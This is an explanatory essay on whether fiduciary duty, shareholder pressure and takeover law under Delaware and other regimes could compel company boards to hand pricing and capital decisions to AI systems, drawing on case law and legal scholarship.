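# Fiduciary duty, shareholder pressure and the handing of corporate control to AI

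## Who controls a company, and what handing control to AI would mean

In a business corporation, shareholders provide the capital, directors hold the power to manage, and officers such as the chief executive do most of the managing. Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties, legal duties to act carefully and loyally for the company and its shareholders. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect this arrangement to force companies to let AI systems make their executive decisions. They argue that once AI makes better decisions than human managers, a board that still leaves decisions to humans will breach its duties, or shareholders will vote it out, or an acquirer will buy the company and hand the decisions to AI.

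AI researchers and legal scholars have both raised versions of the idea. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to firms that give it up. Möslein, in *Robots in the Boardroom*, asked how far the law should allow, or require, human directors to rely on AI. Judging the claim requires knowing who decides what inside a company and who can punish whom.

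### Shareholders, directors and officers

Shareholders' main power is the vote. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it, a company holds an annual meeting to elect directors. By default, each share carries one vote and the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. If the board doesn't hold the meeting, any shareholder can ask a court to order one thirty days after the missed date, or thirteen months after the last meeting if no date was set.

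Directors need only win more votes than their rivals, so those who stand unopposed are in little danger. Their seats are at risk when a shareholder nominates rival candidates and asks the other shareholders to support them. Lawyers call this a proxy contest, after the proxy a shareholder gives to authorise someone else to vote their shares.

Holders of a majority of the shares can also remove directors, with or without cause, under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*. The main exception is a company with a staggered board, which divides its directors into as many as three classes and puts one class up for election each year. Shareholders can normally remove those directors only for cause. An investor who wants a majority on a board with three classes usually has to win at two annual meetings.

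Shareholders cannot, however, give the company orders. Under the same section, the business is managed "by or under the direction of" the board, whose members must be human beings. The words "under the direction of" let a small board that meets a few times a year leave the running of a large company to officers. The board oversees long-term plans and hires and fires the executives, who handle the rest. So a shareholder who wants a retailer to let software set its prices cannot order it to, but can sue, campaign for different directors, or sell to a buyer who will replace them.

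### Why Delaware law matters

An American company chooses which state's law governs its internal affairs, meaning the relations between its shareholders, directors and officers. The State of Delaware's *About Delaware's General Corporation Law* explains that the company need not do business in the state it chooses. The State of Delaware's *Facts and Myths* gives the example of a Delaware corporation that operates mines in ten other states. The corporation must obey the mining laws of all ten, but Delaware law sets its directors' duties to shareholders, and Delaware courts can enforce them.

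Over two-thirds of the Fortune 500 and nearly 70% of US-based companies that went public in 2025 are incorporated in Delaware, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics*. The state's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, has written most of the modern American case law on corporations. Its rulings matter for fiduciary duty because judges have developed most of that law case by case.

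Companies can leave Delaware, and Dell's shareholders approved a move to Texas in 2026 (Law360, *Dell Shareholders Approve Legal Move To Texas*). But Babcock and Sepehri (2025) point out in *Delaware vs Texas* that fiduciary duties in Texas also come mainly from case law. There is little sign of a general exodus. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that Delaware gained about 130,000 registered entities in 2025, bringing the total above 2.28 million, and that its secretary of state thought the unease of early 2025 had lessened.

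### The duties and the business judgment rule

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts before they decide, and to act prudently. They do not have to read everything, but they must look critically at what management gives them. Courts consider how much time directors had, what they reviewed and whether they took expert advice. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes the usual standard as gross negligence, which means judges intervene only when directors depart drastically from what a careful fiduciary would do.

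The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the best interests of the company, and forbids them to put their own interests first. The plainest breach is self-dealing. Directors can also breach the duty by taking unreasonable steps to keep their own seats, which could matter if a board's refusal to hand control to AI looks like self-protection. Directors also may not make the company break the law for profit.

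The business judgment rule is a presumption that directors decided in good faith and on an informed basis. If most of them had no conflicting interest and they acted with care and in good faith, a court will not review the merits of their decision, even if it turned out to be unwise. If a majority had a conflict, the presumption may no longer apply, and the directors will generally have to show that the transaction was entirely fair to the company.

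Delaware also lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

### How shareholders enforce the duties

When directors harm a company, the legal claim belongs to the company, so the board controls it like any other company asset. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Litigation* explains that directors may hesitate to sue a fellow director, especially when all of them are accused. The law therefore allows a shareholder to sue on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. To proceed, the shareholder must either demand that the board bring the claim or show with specific facts that a demand would be futile.

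A dispute at Facebook shows how hard that is. In 2016 the board approved a new class of shares that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his stock and keep voting control. More than three-quarters of the minority shareholders voted against the plan, but it passed on Zuckerberg's votes. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan about a week before the trial was due. By then it had spent about $21.8 million on its defence, and it later paid $68.7 million to the shareholders' lawyers. A pension fund brought a derivative suit to recover the money from the directors.

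The fund lost in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*, where Justice Montgomery-Reeves (2021) wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that a claim of carelessness did not excuse the fund from making a demand on the board. Facebook's charter already protected the directors from damages for carelessness, so the suit did not threaten them in a way that would distort their judgment. The fund also failed to show that most of the board depended on Zuckerberg. Under the test the court adopted, a shareholder must raise real doubt about enough individual directors, because they gained personally, face a substantial likelihood of liability, or lack independence from someone with an interest in the matter. At a company with such a charter clause, a shareholder who can prove only carelessness has little prospect of damages from the directors.

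### Four levels of handing over

"Handing control to AI" covers very different arrangements. Engineers have graded automation for decades, and the history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses five levels for AI agents, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

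Four levels are enough for a company. A retailer, for example, must set prices for several thousand products every week and, once a year, divide its capital budget among new shops, warehouses and refits.

1. AI informs. The system forecasts how sales of each product would respond to a price change and what each warehouse would earn. A pricing manager sets the prices, and the board settles the budget.
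2. AI recommends and a human signs. The system draws up the full price list and a complete budget. The manager and the board approve them, amend them or send them back.
3. AI acts within limits and humans review. The system changes prices by itself within, say, 10% of a reference price, and commits money to projects below $5 million. People set the limits, look at what it has done, and can reverse it.
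4. AI acts and nobody effectively reviews. Prices and projects go through on the system's decision. Reports may still circulate and a committee may still meet, but nobody has the time, the knowledge or the means to disagree.

People at a company can stop reviewing what they sign without any formal change. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention, and point out that an agent that needs one simple approval can be about as risky as one that needs none. A board that passes a 400-page AI budget in twenty minutes keeps formal authority, the legal right to decide, but has probably lost real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. A signature is therefore weak evidence of human control. Better evidence would be how often the reviewers change anything, and whether they could still run the business with the system switched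 off.

The retailer can treat its two decisions differently. Price changes are numerous, small and easy to reverse, and their results arrive within days. A warehouse is a large commitment, and the retailer may not learn for years that it was a mistake. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) argues that owners delegate to managers because managers can respond to what nobody foresaw, and that this flexibility is less valuable when the factors in a decision are computable. Fagan adds that all corporations today rely on managerial discretion, though full automation may become efficient in some domains. Pricing looks like a better candidate than the capital budget. The law may also treat the two differently, since a large budget usually goes to the board and weekly prices do not. *Ownership and Trust* (Langenbucher, 2024) holds that corporate law expects board members, but not employees,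 to own their decisions fully.

Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable system can still be required to consult a person before every step. So however good AI gets, a retailer moves from the top of the list to the bottom only if somebody decides on each move. The prediction that companies will have to hand over control implies that they will no longer be free to decide against these moves.

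### The claim as a chain

The claim has four steps. First, AI makes better decisions than managers do. Second, refusing it therefore costs the company money. Third, courts or investors punish boards for the loss. Fourth, boards either give in and hand control to AI or are replaced by people who do.

A retailer can take the system's recommendations and still have a human sign off on them, so AI alone is "better" only if it outperforms AI with a human reviewer. The gain from removing the reviewer has to exceed the value of catching the errors that the reviewer would have caught. Feng and colleagues accept that this can happen when the material is too complex for the user, whose interventions then add mistakes. It is also likely if prices have to change faster than anyone can approve them.

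Suppose, using invented figures, that the retailer sells $10 billion of goods a year at a profit of $300 million, and that AI pricing would raise profit by 0.5% of sales. The gain would be $50 million a year, a sixth of current profit, and if investors value the company at fifteen times its profit, it would be worth $750 million to them. But if the retailer could gain $49 million a year with a manager still signing the price list, keeping the signature would cost $1 million a year, and hardly anyone would start a fight for control of the company over that amount.

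Punishment also depends on whether outsiders can see the loss and trace it to the refusal. Comparison with competitors may reveal poor pricing within months, whereas the state of the economy can mask a poor capital budget for years. A board under pressure may also buy better AI advice and keep approving decisions itself, in which case the company has changed its methods but kept control.

### Three channels, and competition

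A board can come under shareholder pressure in three ways. Shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' fiduciary duty. An activist investor, often a hedge fund, can buy a stake, press for changes and threaten a proxy contest if the board refuses. Finally, a buyer that thinks it can run the company more profitably can try to take it over, in what economists call the market for corporate control.

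Competition for customers does not work through shareholders, though it is often confused with fiduciary duty and shareholder pressure. It affects family firms with no outside investors as much as it affects a company like Facebook, where no activist could win an election against a founder with most of the votes.

Competition also differs from the threat of takeover because a bidder is interested in any increase in profit, while a rival shop suffers only if customers or suppliers have a reason to go elsewhere. If AI lets one retailer cut its costs and then its prices, the shops that refused AI lose trade. If the AI instead earns its $50 million by finding prices it can raise, those shops may gain customers, but they also become more attractive to a bidder who wants to use AI to raise their prices too.

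### Legal and practical compulsion

A board is legally compelled to adopt AI if a court would penalise it for refusing. It is compelled in practice if refusing would make the directors lose their seats, or the company lose its independence or its market, regardless of how a court would rule.

Directors can easily confuse fiduciary duty with shareholder pressure. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the choice to deploy AI as part of the board's responsibility for strategy, and describes legal duties as a complement to market-based controls on managers. The article calls the duty to act in the company's best interests mandatory but rarely enforced, and observes that directors do not want their companies left behind. A director in that position may well say that fiduciary duty leaves no choice, when they actually fear that shareholders will vote them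 out at the next election.

Whether the pressure is legal or practical affects what anyone could do about it. Legal compulsion would apply to every company under the same law, and a legislature or a higher court could lift it by changing the rule. Practical compulsion varies with the strength of a company's rivals, how it elects its board and who holds the votes, and a board can sometimes resist if it is willing to accept the consequences. The retailer's directors would face legal compulsion if a shareholder could win a judgment against them for keeping human price-setters. If a fund with 6% of the shares won three board seats by promising to automate pricing, the pressure would be just as real, even with no court involved.

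## Whether directors must maximise profit or accept the highest bid

American courts don't enforce a duty to maximise profit against directors who are running a business, although many people believe that passing up profit is illegal. Such a duty would leave the retailer's board little choice about AI pricing once somebody had shown that it paid. Rhee (2023), in *The Neoliberal Corporate Purpose of Dodge v. Ford and Shareholder Primacy*, reports that no court has held a board liable merely for failing to maximise operating profit, provided the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith.

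The belief that directors must maximise profit or accept the highest bid has a source in case law, and directors do sometimes lose in court. They are most at risk when they disclaim any interest in shareholders' returns, protect themselves, or put the company up for sale.

### Ford, the Cubs and craigslist

In 1916 Ford Motor Company had a surplus of almost $112 million, and Henry Ford, its controlling shareholder, decided to stop paying special dividends. He wanted to build a smelter, roughly double the plant, and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. John and Horace Dodge, who owned about a tenth of the shares, sued for a dividend and asked the court to stop the expansion. The trial court granted both requests.

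In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, Justice Ostrander (1919) wrote for the Michigan Supreme Court that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". He added that directors may choose the means to that end but may not change the end itself. The court upheld a lower court's order that Ford pay a dividend of more than $19 million.

The court also let the expansion go ahead. Ostrander calculated that the lower price would cost the company at least $48 million a year, and accepted that the plan would make the business less profitable in the short run. But he wrote that judges "are not business experts", and he treated prices and wages as matters for directors to decide. Anyone who cites the case to show that a retailer must adopt profitable AI pricing has to explain why the court let Ford sell his cars for $80 less than buyers would pay.

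Rhee regards the sentence about profit as dictum, a remark on which the decision did not depend. The court could have ordered the dividend simply because Ford had treated the minority shareholders arbitrarily. Three of the eight justices agreed with the result but not with everything Ostrander wrote about dividends, and Rhee infers that they objected to the sentence about profit, although they didn't say so. Between 1919 and 2019 other courts cited the case only 70 times. Rhee counts eight opinions that drew on its remarks about corporate purpose, all in passing.

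Shlensky v. Wrigley (1968) is a closer parallel to refusing AI, because the company had turned down a technology that all its rivals used. Philip Wrigley, the president of the Chicago Cubs baseball club and owner of about 80% of its shares, would not install floodlights. The other nineteen major-league teams played night games, and the Cubs lost money on baseball every year from 1961 to 1965. William Shlensky, a lawyer who, according to the Illinois Courts, owned two shares, sued for damages and for an order to install lights. He alleged that Wrigley thought of baseball as a daytime sport, worried about the neighbourhood, and had admitted he was not interested in whether lights would make the club money.

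The trial court dismissed the complaint, and an Illinois appeals court upheld the dismissal, even taking the alleged facts as true. The appeal judges suggested possible business reasons for Wrigley's decision not to install lights, since a run-down neighbourhood could put off customers and reduce the value of the ballpark. They did not decide whether he was right. In their view, a court should not interfere unless the directors' conduct at least bordered on fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest, and a mere failure to "follow the crowd" was not enough. The ruling doesn't bind Delaware's courts, but the club was a Delaware corporation and the judges drew on Delaware's standards. The lawsuit did not change the club's policy, but the Tribune Company began to explore installing lights after it bought the Cubs in 1981.

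The craigslist case went worse for the directors. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned most of craigslist, a classified advertising website that charged only for some job and apartment listings. eBay owned 28.4%. After eBay launched a competing site in 2007, the two men adopted a poison pill, which dilutes any shareholder whose stake passes a set limit by letting the others buy new shares at a discount. They also staggered the board, so that eBay was no longer guaranteed a seat, and issued new shares on terms that reduced eBay's stake to 24.9%.

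eBay sued. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chancellor Chandler (2010) cancelled the pill and the share issue but let the staggered board stand. Newmark and Buckmaster had argued that the pill would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. Chandler found that they had really wanted to punish eBay. He also held that directors of a for-profit company cannot use a pill to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization".

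*The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) notes that many commentators have read the opinion as a decisive ruling that a for-profit company may pursue only shareholder wealth. The opinion's practical effect was narrower, because Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for more listings and accepted that the two men could preserve its culture as long as they held a majority. He also applied a stricter test than courts apply to ordinary business decisions. Under the business judgment rule, he wrote, a court will not question a rational view that higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular culture will eventually benefit shareholders.

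### A board that rejects an AI plan

Suppose the retailer, which makes $300 million a year in profit, receives a plan to let an AI system set its prices and divide its capital budget without human approval. The forecast is a 10% rise in profit, or $30 million a year. The board of seven outsiders and two executives studies the plan over two meetings and rejects it, and a shareholder sues over the lost profit.

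The shareholder has to bring a derivative suit and, as in the Facebook case, must first show why the board should not decide whether to sue. To overcome the business judgment rule, as Chandler explains, the shareholder then needs evidence that most of the directors had a personal interest in the decision, were not fully informed or did not act in good faith. A missed profit, however large, does not by itself prove any of these.

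The complaint must also allege harm, which Shlensky's did not do adequately. He considered the cost of installing lights but not of operating them, and he did not allege that night games had made money for the other clubs. The retailer's shareholder would need to allege a net gain after accounting for the cost of the system, its mistakes and any customers it drove away. Results from similar retailers would support that claim, but a forecast from the company selling the system would be weak evidence.

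The claim would probably fail even with stronger evidence, because the court would ask only whether the decision had a rational business purpose. If several competitors had reported gains of 10%, the outside directors could still reply that they don't want to depend on one supplier for the company's most important decisions, or that human buyers notice when a price is absurd.

Courts have deferred to boards even when the gain was close to certain, as with a tax saving, so this deference may not weaken as AI forecasts become more reliable. According to Rhee, courts have rejected complaints that a company overpaid its employees, missed a profitable opportunity or failed to avoid tax by lawful means.

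The shareholder would have a better case if the directors had rejected the plan without finding out what it offered, because directors have a duty to be informed. The reason they gave could also matter. They would be fairly safe if the minutes recorded that human buyers serve the company better in the long run. Recording that the plan would benefit shareholders both now and later, but that the board preferred to keep people in work for its own sake, would be much riskier. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware whom Rhee quotes, reads the Ford and craigslist cases to mean that directors admit a breach of duty if they admit to treating an interest other than the shareholders' as an end in itself. Few boards need to make that admission, because they can usually say that treating employees well helps recruitment or reputation.

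### Executives who protect their own jobs

The shareholder's best hope is to prove that executives blocked the plan because they wanted to keep their own jobs. That would be a breach of the duty of loyalty, so the company's charter could not shield them from damages. The evidence would have to be specific. For example, the chief executive might have told the finance chief in an email that the company would need neither of them once the system was running. The two might then have told the board that a trial had raised profit by 1%, when the true figure was 10%.

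Much would still depend on the other seven directors, whose seats the pricing software does not threaten. If they knew the true results and the executives' motives and still rejected the plan, the business judgment rule would probably protect the decision, because most of the board had no conflict. If the executives misled them, the board was not fully informed, and the executives could be liable for disloyalty. But that claim would belong to the company, and seven independent directors could probably judge fairly whether to pursue it. The shareholder might therefore have to leave that decision to them, and they might prefer to dismiss the chief executive rather than sue.

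The shareholder would have a stronger case if five of the nine directors were executives who stood to lose their jobs, or were too dependent on the chief executive to disagree. The directors would then generally have to prove that rejecting the plan was entirely fair to the company.

A judge would probably want evidence that self-interest drove the decision. Almost every manager would rather not lose their job to software, and if that preference were enough, shareholders could challenge any decision to keep people doing the work. Even if the shareholders won, the company might not adopt the AI system. The executives might have to pay for the lost profit, but the usual remedy for a conflicted decision is for people without the conflict to decide again, and they could also reject the plan.

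Executives can also have a personal reason to favour AI because, as Rhee points out, companies tie their pay to the share price. A chief executive whose shares would rise on news of an AI plan is not a neutral judge of it. Directors should be as wary of an inflated forecast as of a trial whose results have been hidden.

### When a buyer makes an offer

A takeover bid gives judges more reason to examine a board's motives, because directors who turn away a buyer also keep their own seats. In Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court required directors to justify their defences before they could rely on the business judgment rule. Chandler explains that they must show that they reasonably perceived a threat to the company and that their response was proportionate. They may not coerce shareholders or make a takeover impossible.

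The Delaware Supreme Court first approved the poison pill as a defence against two-tier bids, in which the buyer offers better terms for the first shares it buys than for the rest. Shareholders may rush to accept such a bid at a poor price for fear of getting an even worse one. Later cases allowed boards to use pills against bids that were simply too low.

Suppose the stock market values the retailer at $4.5 billion, and a buyer offers $4.8 billion in cash because it plans to let AI run pricing and the capital budget. Air Products v. Airgas (2011) suggests that the board does not have to accept. Air Products offered $60 a share in cash for its rival Airgas and eventually raised the offer to $70. It also won three seats on the Airgas board, but the board remained unanimous that the price was inadequate, according to the legal publisher JD Supra.

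The judge, who had decided the craigslist case five months earlier, let Airgas's board keep its poison pill. *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, stresses that the offer was not coercive, that the buyer had the money, and that the shareholders had had a full year to hear the board's objections. Jones Day's *Delaware Chancery Court Upholds Poison Pill in Takeover Battle for Airgas* (2011) says that under Delaware law the board, not the shareholders, has the power to defeat an inadequate bid.

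The ruling does not let a board refuse every offer for ever. The judge refused to endorse a policy of "just say never", and the Airgas directors were independent and had relied on three outside financial advisers (Hamilton, 2011). Richards, Layton & Finger's *Air Products & Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc* (2011) reports that the judge also said Delaware Supreme Court precedent constrained his decision.

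One of those precedents was Paramount v. Time (1989 to 1990), in which the Delaware courts let Time's directors go ahead with a plan to combine with Warner Communications despite a cash bid from Paramount. The directors could keep to their long-term plan and, to some extent, protect a culture of journalistic independence. In the craigslist case, Chandler called this a "muted embrace" of corporate culture and insisted that protecting a culture must at some point produce value for shareholders. If the retailer's directors said that human buyers were part of its character, they would have to explain how keeping them benefited shareholders.

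The retailer's board would also find it harder than the Airgas board did to call the price inadequate. At fifteen times its current profit, the company is worth $4.5 billion, and the buyer is offering $4.8 billion. The extra $30 million a year from AI would raise the company's value to $4.95 billion, which is more than the offer, but the directors have already rejected the AI plan. They could hardly ask shareholders to wait for gains they had decided not to pursue, so they would need another credible way to make the company worth more than $4.8 billion.

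Directors would also find it hard to object that the buyer's AI might fail. Shareholders would bear that risk only if they were paid in the buyer's shares rather than in cash.

Once a board decides to sell the company, the directors' duty is to get the best price for shareholders. In Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that this duty replaced the duty to preserve the company once its break-up had become inevitable. The same duty applies when a board sells control of a company for cash.

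So if the retailer's directors put it up for sale and receive a second cash offer, of $4.6 billion, from a buyer who promises to keep human managers, they cannot choose that offer because of the promise. If both deals are equally likely to close, they must prefer the $4.8 billion offer. This is the closest Delaware law comes to forcing a company under AI control. But the duty is to get the better price, so if the buyer with human managers raised its offer to $4.9 billion, the directors would have to prefer that one.

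### Company purpose outside the Delaware model

Some legislatures have written employees more explicitly into directors' duties. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* compares four models in common-law countries. Statutes in Australia, Ireland and South Africa do not mention employees in the duty to act in the company's best interests, although directors may still consider them.

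Section 172 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. In doing so, they must "have regard to" employees and other groups, whose interests do not override those of the shareholders. A British board could reject the AI plan partly because of its effect on staff, but it would have to connect that effect to the company's long-term success.

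Canada and New Zealand passed laws that expressly allow, but do not require, directors to consider wider interests, and New Zealand's government has since proposed repealing its provision. India's 2013 Companies Act goes further by listing employees, the community and the environment alongside shareholders. An Indian board would not need to justify protecting jobs as a way to increase profit. But because the Act doesn't rank these interests, the board could probably defend adopting the AI plan as well.

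The wording would seldom decide a lawsuit over AI, because courts in these countries also leave such choices to directors. When the environmental group ClientEarth challenged how Shell's directors had handled climate change, the English court treated weighing different considerations as a commercial decision. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* expects that shareholders who object to a company adopting AI, or not adopting it, will find it hard to succeed.

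In Ireland, for example, directors are generally protected if they believed they were acting in the company's interests. They can lose that protection if they gave those interests no thought, acted in bad faith or withheld material information from the board. An executive who hid the results of an AI trial from the board would risk losing it on the last of these grounds.

Britain differs more sharply from Delaware over takeover bids. The UK's Takeover Code generally forbids a board to frustrate a bid without shareholders' approval, so a British retailer's board could not by itself use a poison pill to hold off the $4.8 billion offer the way Airgas held off Air Products.

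Delaware also lets founders form a public benefit corporation, whose charter names a public benefit. A retailer, for example, could name the preservation of skilled work. The directors must balance that benefit, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the shareholders' financial interests. Newmark and Buckmaster had chosen an ordinary for-profit corporation and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, and Chandler held them to the duties that came with that choice. But shareholders still elect the directors of a public benefit corporation, so the form protects a board from lawsuits more than it protects it from investors who want to replace it.

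### The dispute over shareholder primacy

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should put shareholders' wealth before other interests. Its defenders point out that shareholders receive only what is left after the company has paid everyone else, while employees can rely on their contracts and on employment law. A single goal also makes managers easier to judge, because executives who can appeal to any interest can justify almost anything, including a refusal to adopt software that would replace them. Investors such as eBay also have reason to want protection from founders who would rather use the company for purposes other than making shareholders money.

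Critics reply that employees also put years of effort and skill into a company, and that directors should balance their claims against those of shareholders. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court observed that modern corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. Rhee argues that shareholder primacy is a political choice that American law adopted only in the 1980s and could change again. He also argues that enforcing it directly would be contradictory, since judges cannot both defer to directors' business decisions and punish them for making too little profit.

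The two sides disagree less about what courts do. Under Strine's argument, the directors at legal risk are mainly those who openly put another interest first. Rhee accepts that shareholder primacy has become a rule of corporate law, but argues that it works almost without enforcement. He says executives follow it because their pay depends on the share price, judges keep endorsing the principle, and most of the people around them believe in it. A board could therefore hand its pricing to AI, sincerely believing that the law required it, even though no court would have penalised the board for refusing.

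## Whether directors can be liable for ignoring AI, or for trusting it

Delaware directors who ignore useful AI are unlikely to pay damages for doing so. The risk is greater, though still small, if they use an AI system and disregard warnings about what it does. Some legal scholars nonetheless expect that directors' duty to inform themselves will grow into a duty to consult AI.

### The sale of Trans Union

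The best-known case on uninformed directors is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, who was nearly 65 and due to retire, ran Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars. In September 1980 he suggested to the investor Jay Pritzker that Pritzker buy it for $55 a share, or about $690 million, when the shares were trading at about $38. Van Gorkom had not asked anyone what the company was worth. He chose $55 because a buyer could borrow much of the money and repay most of the loan from Trans Union's own cash.

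Pritzker wanted an answer within three days. The board met on a Saturday for two hours, listened to Van Gorkom for twenty minutes and approved the sale without studying any documents. The finance chief told the directors that $55 was at the low end of a fair range, and nobody asked him how he knew. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

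Nobody accused the directors of bad faith, and four of them ran other companies. The court still found them grossly negligent, holding that directors must inform themselves of "all material information reasonably available to them" before they decide. The high price did not excuse them, because they believed the stock market undervalued the company and had no other measure of its worth.

The directors also pleaded that their lawyer had warned them that shareholders might sue if the board turned the offer down, but that did not help them either. A board that adopted an AI plan only because a consultant said the law required it would be making a similar mistake.

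### The AI judgment rule

*AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) applies directors' duty to be informed to their use of AI. The business judgment rule protects directors only if they were reasonably informed. AI can analyse far more data than people can, so it can give directors relevant information that human experts alone could not. As AI becomes cheaper, more accurate and more common, directors will find it harder to justify not using it. Eventually a court may treat a decision made without AI as uninformed, and the directors would lose the rule's protection. Helleringer and Möslein call this the AI judgment rule. They also speculate that courts might expect directors to use AI to correct their own biases, such as noticing only the evidence that supports what they already believe.

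Other scholars have reached similar conclusions. Board Agenda reported in 2023 that Floris Mertens of Ghent University thought the duty to be informed could evolve into a "duty to rely on the output of AI", mainly where a decision rests on data analysis. Petrin's *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026) argues that directors who don't use AI may fall short of their duties once its use is commonplace and clearly improves results. Zhao's *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Decisions* proposes a legal duty to consult AI and to disclose how the board responded.

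These are forecasts and proposals. Petrin describes judicial guidance on directors' AI-related duties as absent or severely limited.

Helleringer and Möslein offer too little evidence to conclude that a board without AI is uninformed just because AI supplies more information. Their main example is Coca-Cola, which reported a 189% rise in sales from marketing based on data and AI. The figure presumably refers to particular campaigns, since the company's total sales did not nearly triple, and it is weak evidence of how AI affects decisions that reach a board.

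Helleringer and Möslein themselves limit the rule to questions on which past data are a good guide. They report that predictions of a newly hired executive's performance leave 70% of the variation unexplained, and see little use for such methods in an unprecedented geopolitical crisis. The rule fits the retailer's weekly prices well, because the company has years of sales data and can check each forecast within days. It is much harder to apply to a warehouse whose value depends on a trade war.

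### How much information is enough

Directors can also reply that they already had enough information. In the RJR Nabisco case of 1989, Chancellor Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that how much information a board should gather is itself a business judgment, which courts are poorly equipped to make. A board may therefore decide that an AI study would cost too much or take too long.

Helleringer and Möslein accept that directors may weigh the cost of information against its value. But they point out that courts review this weighing more closely than the business decision itself, and require a minimum level of information, which Trans Union's board did not have.

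The minimum does not require directors to consult any particular source. In the Trans Union case, the Supreme Court of Delaware said that the directors had not needed an outside valuation or an investment bank's opinion, because a company's own staff are often better placed to judge its worth. It faulted the directors for having no sound valuation from anybody. If a board can sell a whole company without asking a bank, it can probably choose a warehouse site without asking an AI system, as long as it studies the choice properly in some other way.

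Directors would be in a weaker position if the company already had the AI's analysis. Suppose the retailer's planning staff had run an AI forecast showing that the proposed warehouse would lose money, and put it in the board papers. Directors who approved the warehouse without opening the forecast could hardly say the information was not reasonably available. So as a company uses AI more at lower levels, its directors will have to read more AI output.

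Even grossly negligent directors would probably not pay damages, because charter clauses like Facebook's are now ubiquitous. *Cooking Caremark?* traces these clauses to the Trans Union ruling, which alarmed directors and their insurers and led the Delaware legislature to authorise them in section 102(b)(7). A court can still order directors to act, for example to delay a merger until they have informed themselves.

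Executives have less protection. Since August 2022, a charter has been able to protect senior officers such as the chief executive and finance chief, as the National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)* explains. But under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, that protection doesn't extend to suits by the company or by shareholders on its behalf. If the retailer loses profit because its chief executive carelessly discarded the results of an AI trial, the loss is the company's, so the charter would not protect the chief executive. However, a shareholder trying to sue on the company's behalf would face the same obstacle as the pension fund in the Facebook case.

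An AI judgment rule is more likely to take hold in Germany. German directors must themselves prove that they gathered appropriate information, and according to *Ownership and Trust*, courts have at times required them to collect everything available. Many German scholars think this requirement is too strict. While it lasts, a German board that did not consult a cheap and reliable AI forecast would find that harder to justify than a Delaware board would.

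### Radios on tugboats

Courts have sometimes required a technology before most of an industry had adopted it. The classic American example is The T.J. Hooper (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Forecasters had broadcast warnings by radio, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug companies supplied receivers, so the owners could say they had followed industry custom. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway. He reasoned that a receiver was cheap and useful, and that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt new equipment.

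In a later case, United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), Hand put the reasoning into a formula. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss.

Suppose the retailer's staff choose the right warehouse site 70% of the time, AI would raise that to 75%, and a wrong choice costs $40 million. The AI reduces the chance of a mistake by five percentage points, so it saves an average of 5% × $40 million, or $2 million. If the study costs $200,000, a careful company would buy it under Hand's formula.

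A shareholder could not win with that sum alone. Hand applied the ordinary standard of negligence, whereas a Delaware court asks whether directors were grossly negligent. A board that questioned its staff and compared several sites has not departed drastically from what careful directors do, even if it passed up a study worth ten times its price. The figures would also be much harder to establish. A radio's use was obvious, and other tugs on the route that had heard the forecast took shelter. To show that AI would have picked a better site, the shareholder would need a record of the AI's past choices at similar companies.

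Courts also have less reason to protect shareholders from poor business decisions than to protect cargo owners from storm losses. Shareholders invest to share in business risk, and they can spread it over many companies. This helps explain why the directors of the Chicago Cubs won, although every other major-league team played under lights, when the tug owners had lost for lacking radios that few of their competitors had.

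Hand's reasoning applies better to risk management and legal compliance, where directors have less discretion. *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (Langenbucher 2024) gives the example of a bank manager who ignores cybersecurity risks because measuring them would cost too much, an excuse a judge would not accept. Petrin says directors may first have to use AI in compliance and risk management, since many companies already use it there and the benefits tend to exceed the costs.

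### A duty to consult is not a duty to obey

Hand faulted the tug owners because their captains could not hear the forecast, but he did not say that captains must do whatever a forecaster advises. An AI judgment rule would work the same way, because a duty to be informed covers what directors know when they decide and leaves the decision to them.

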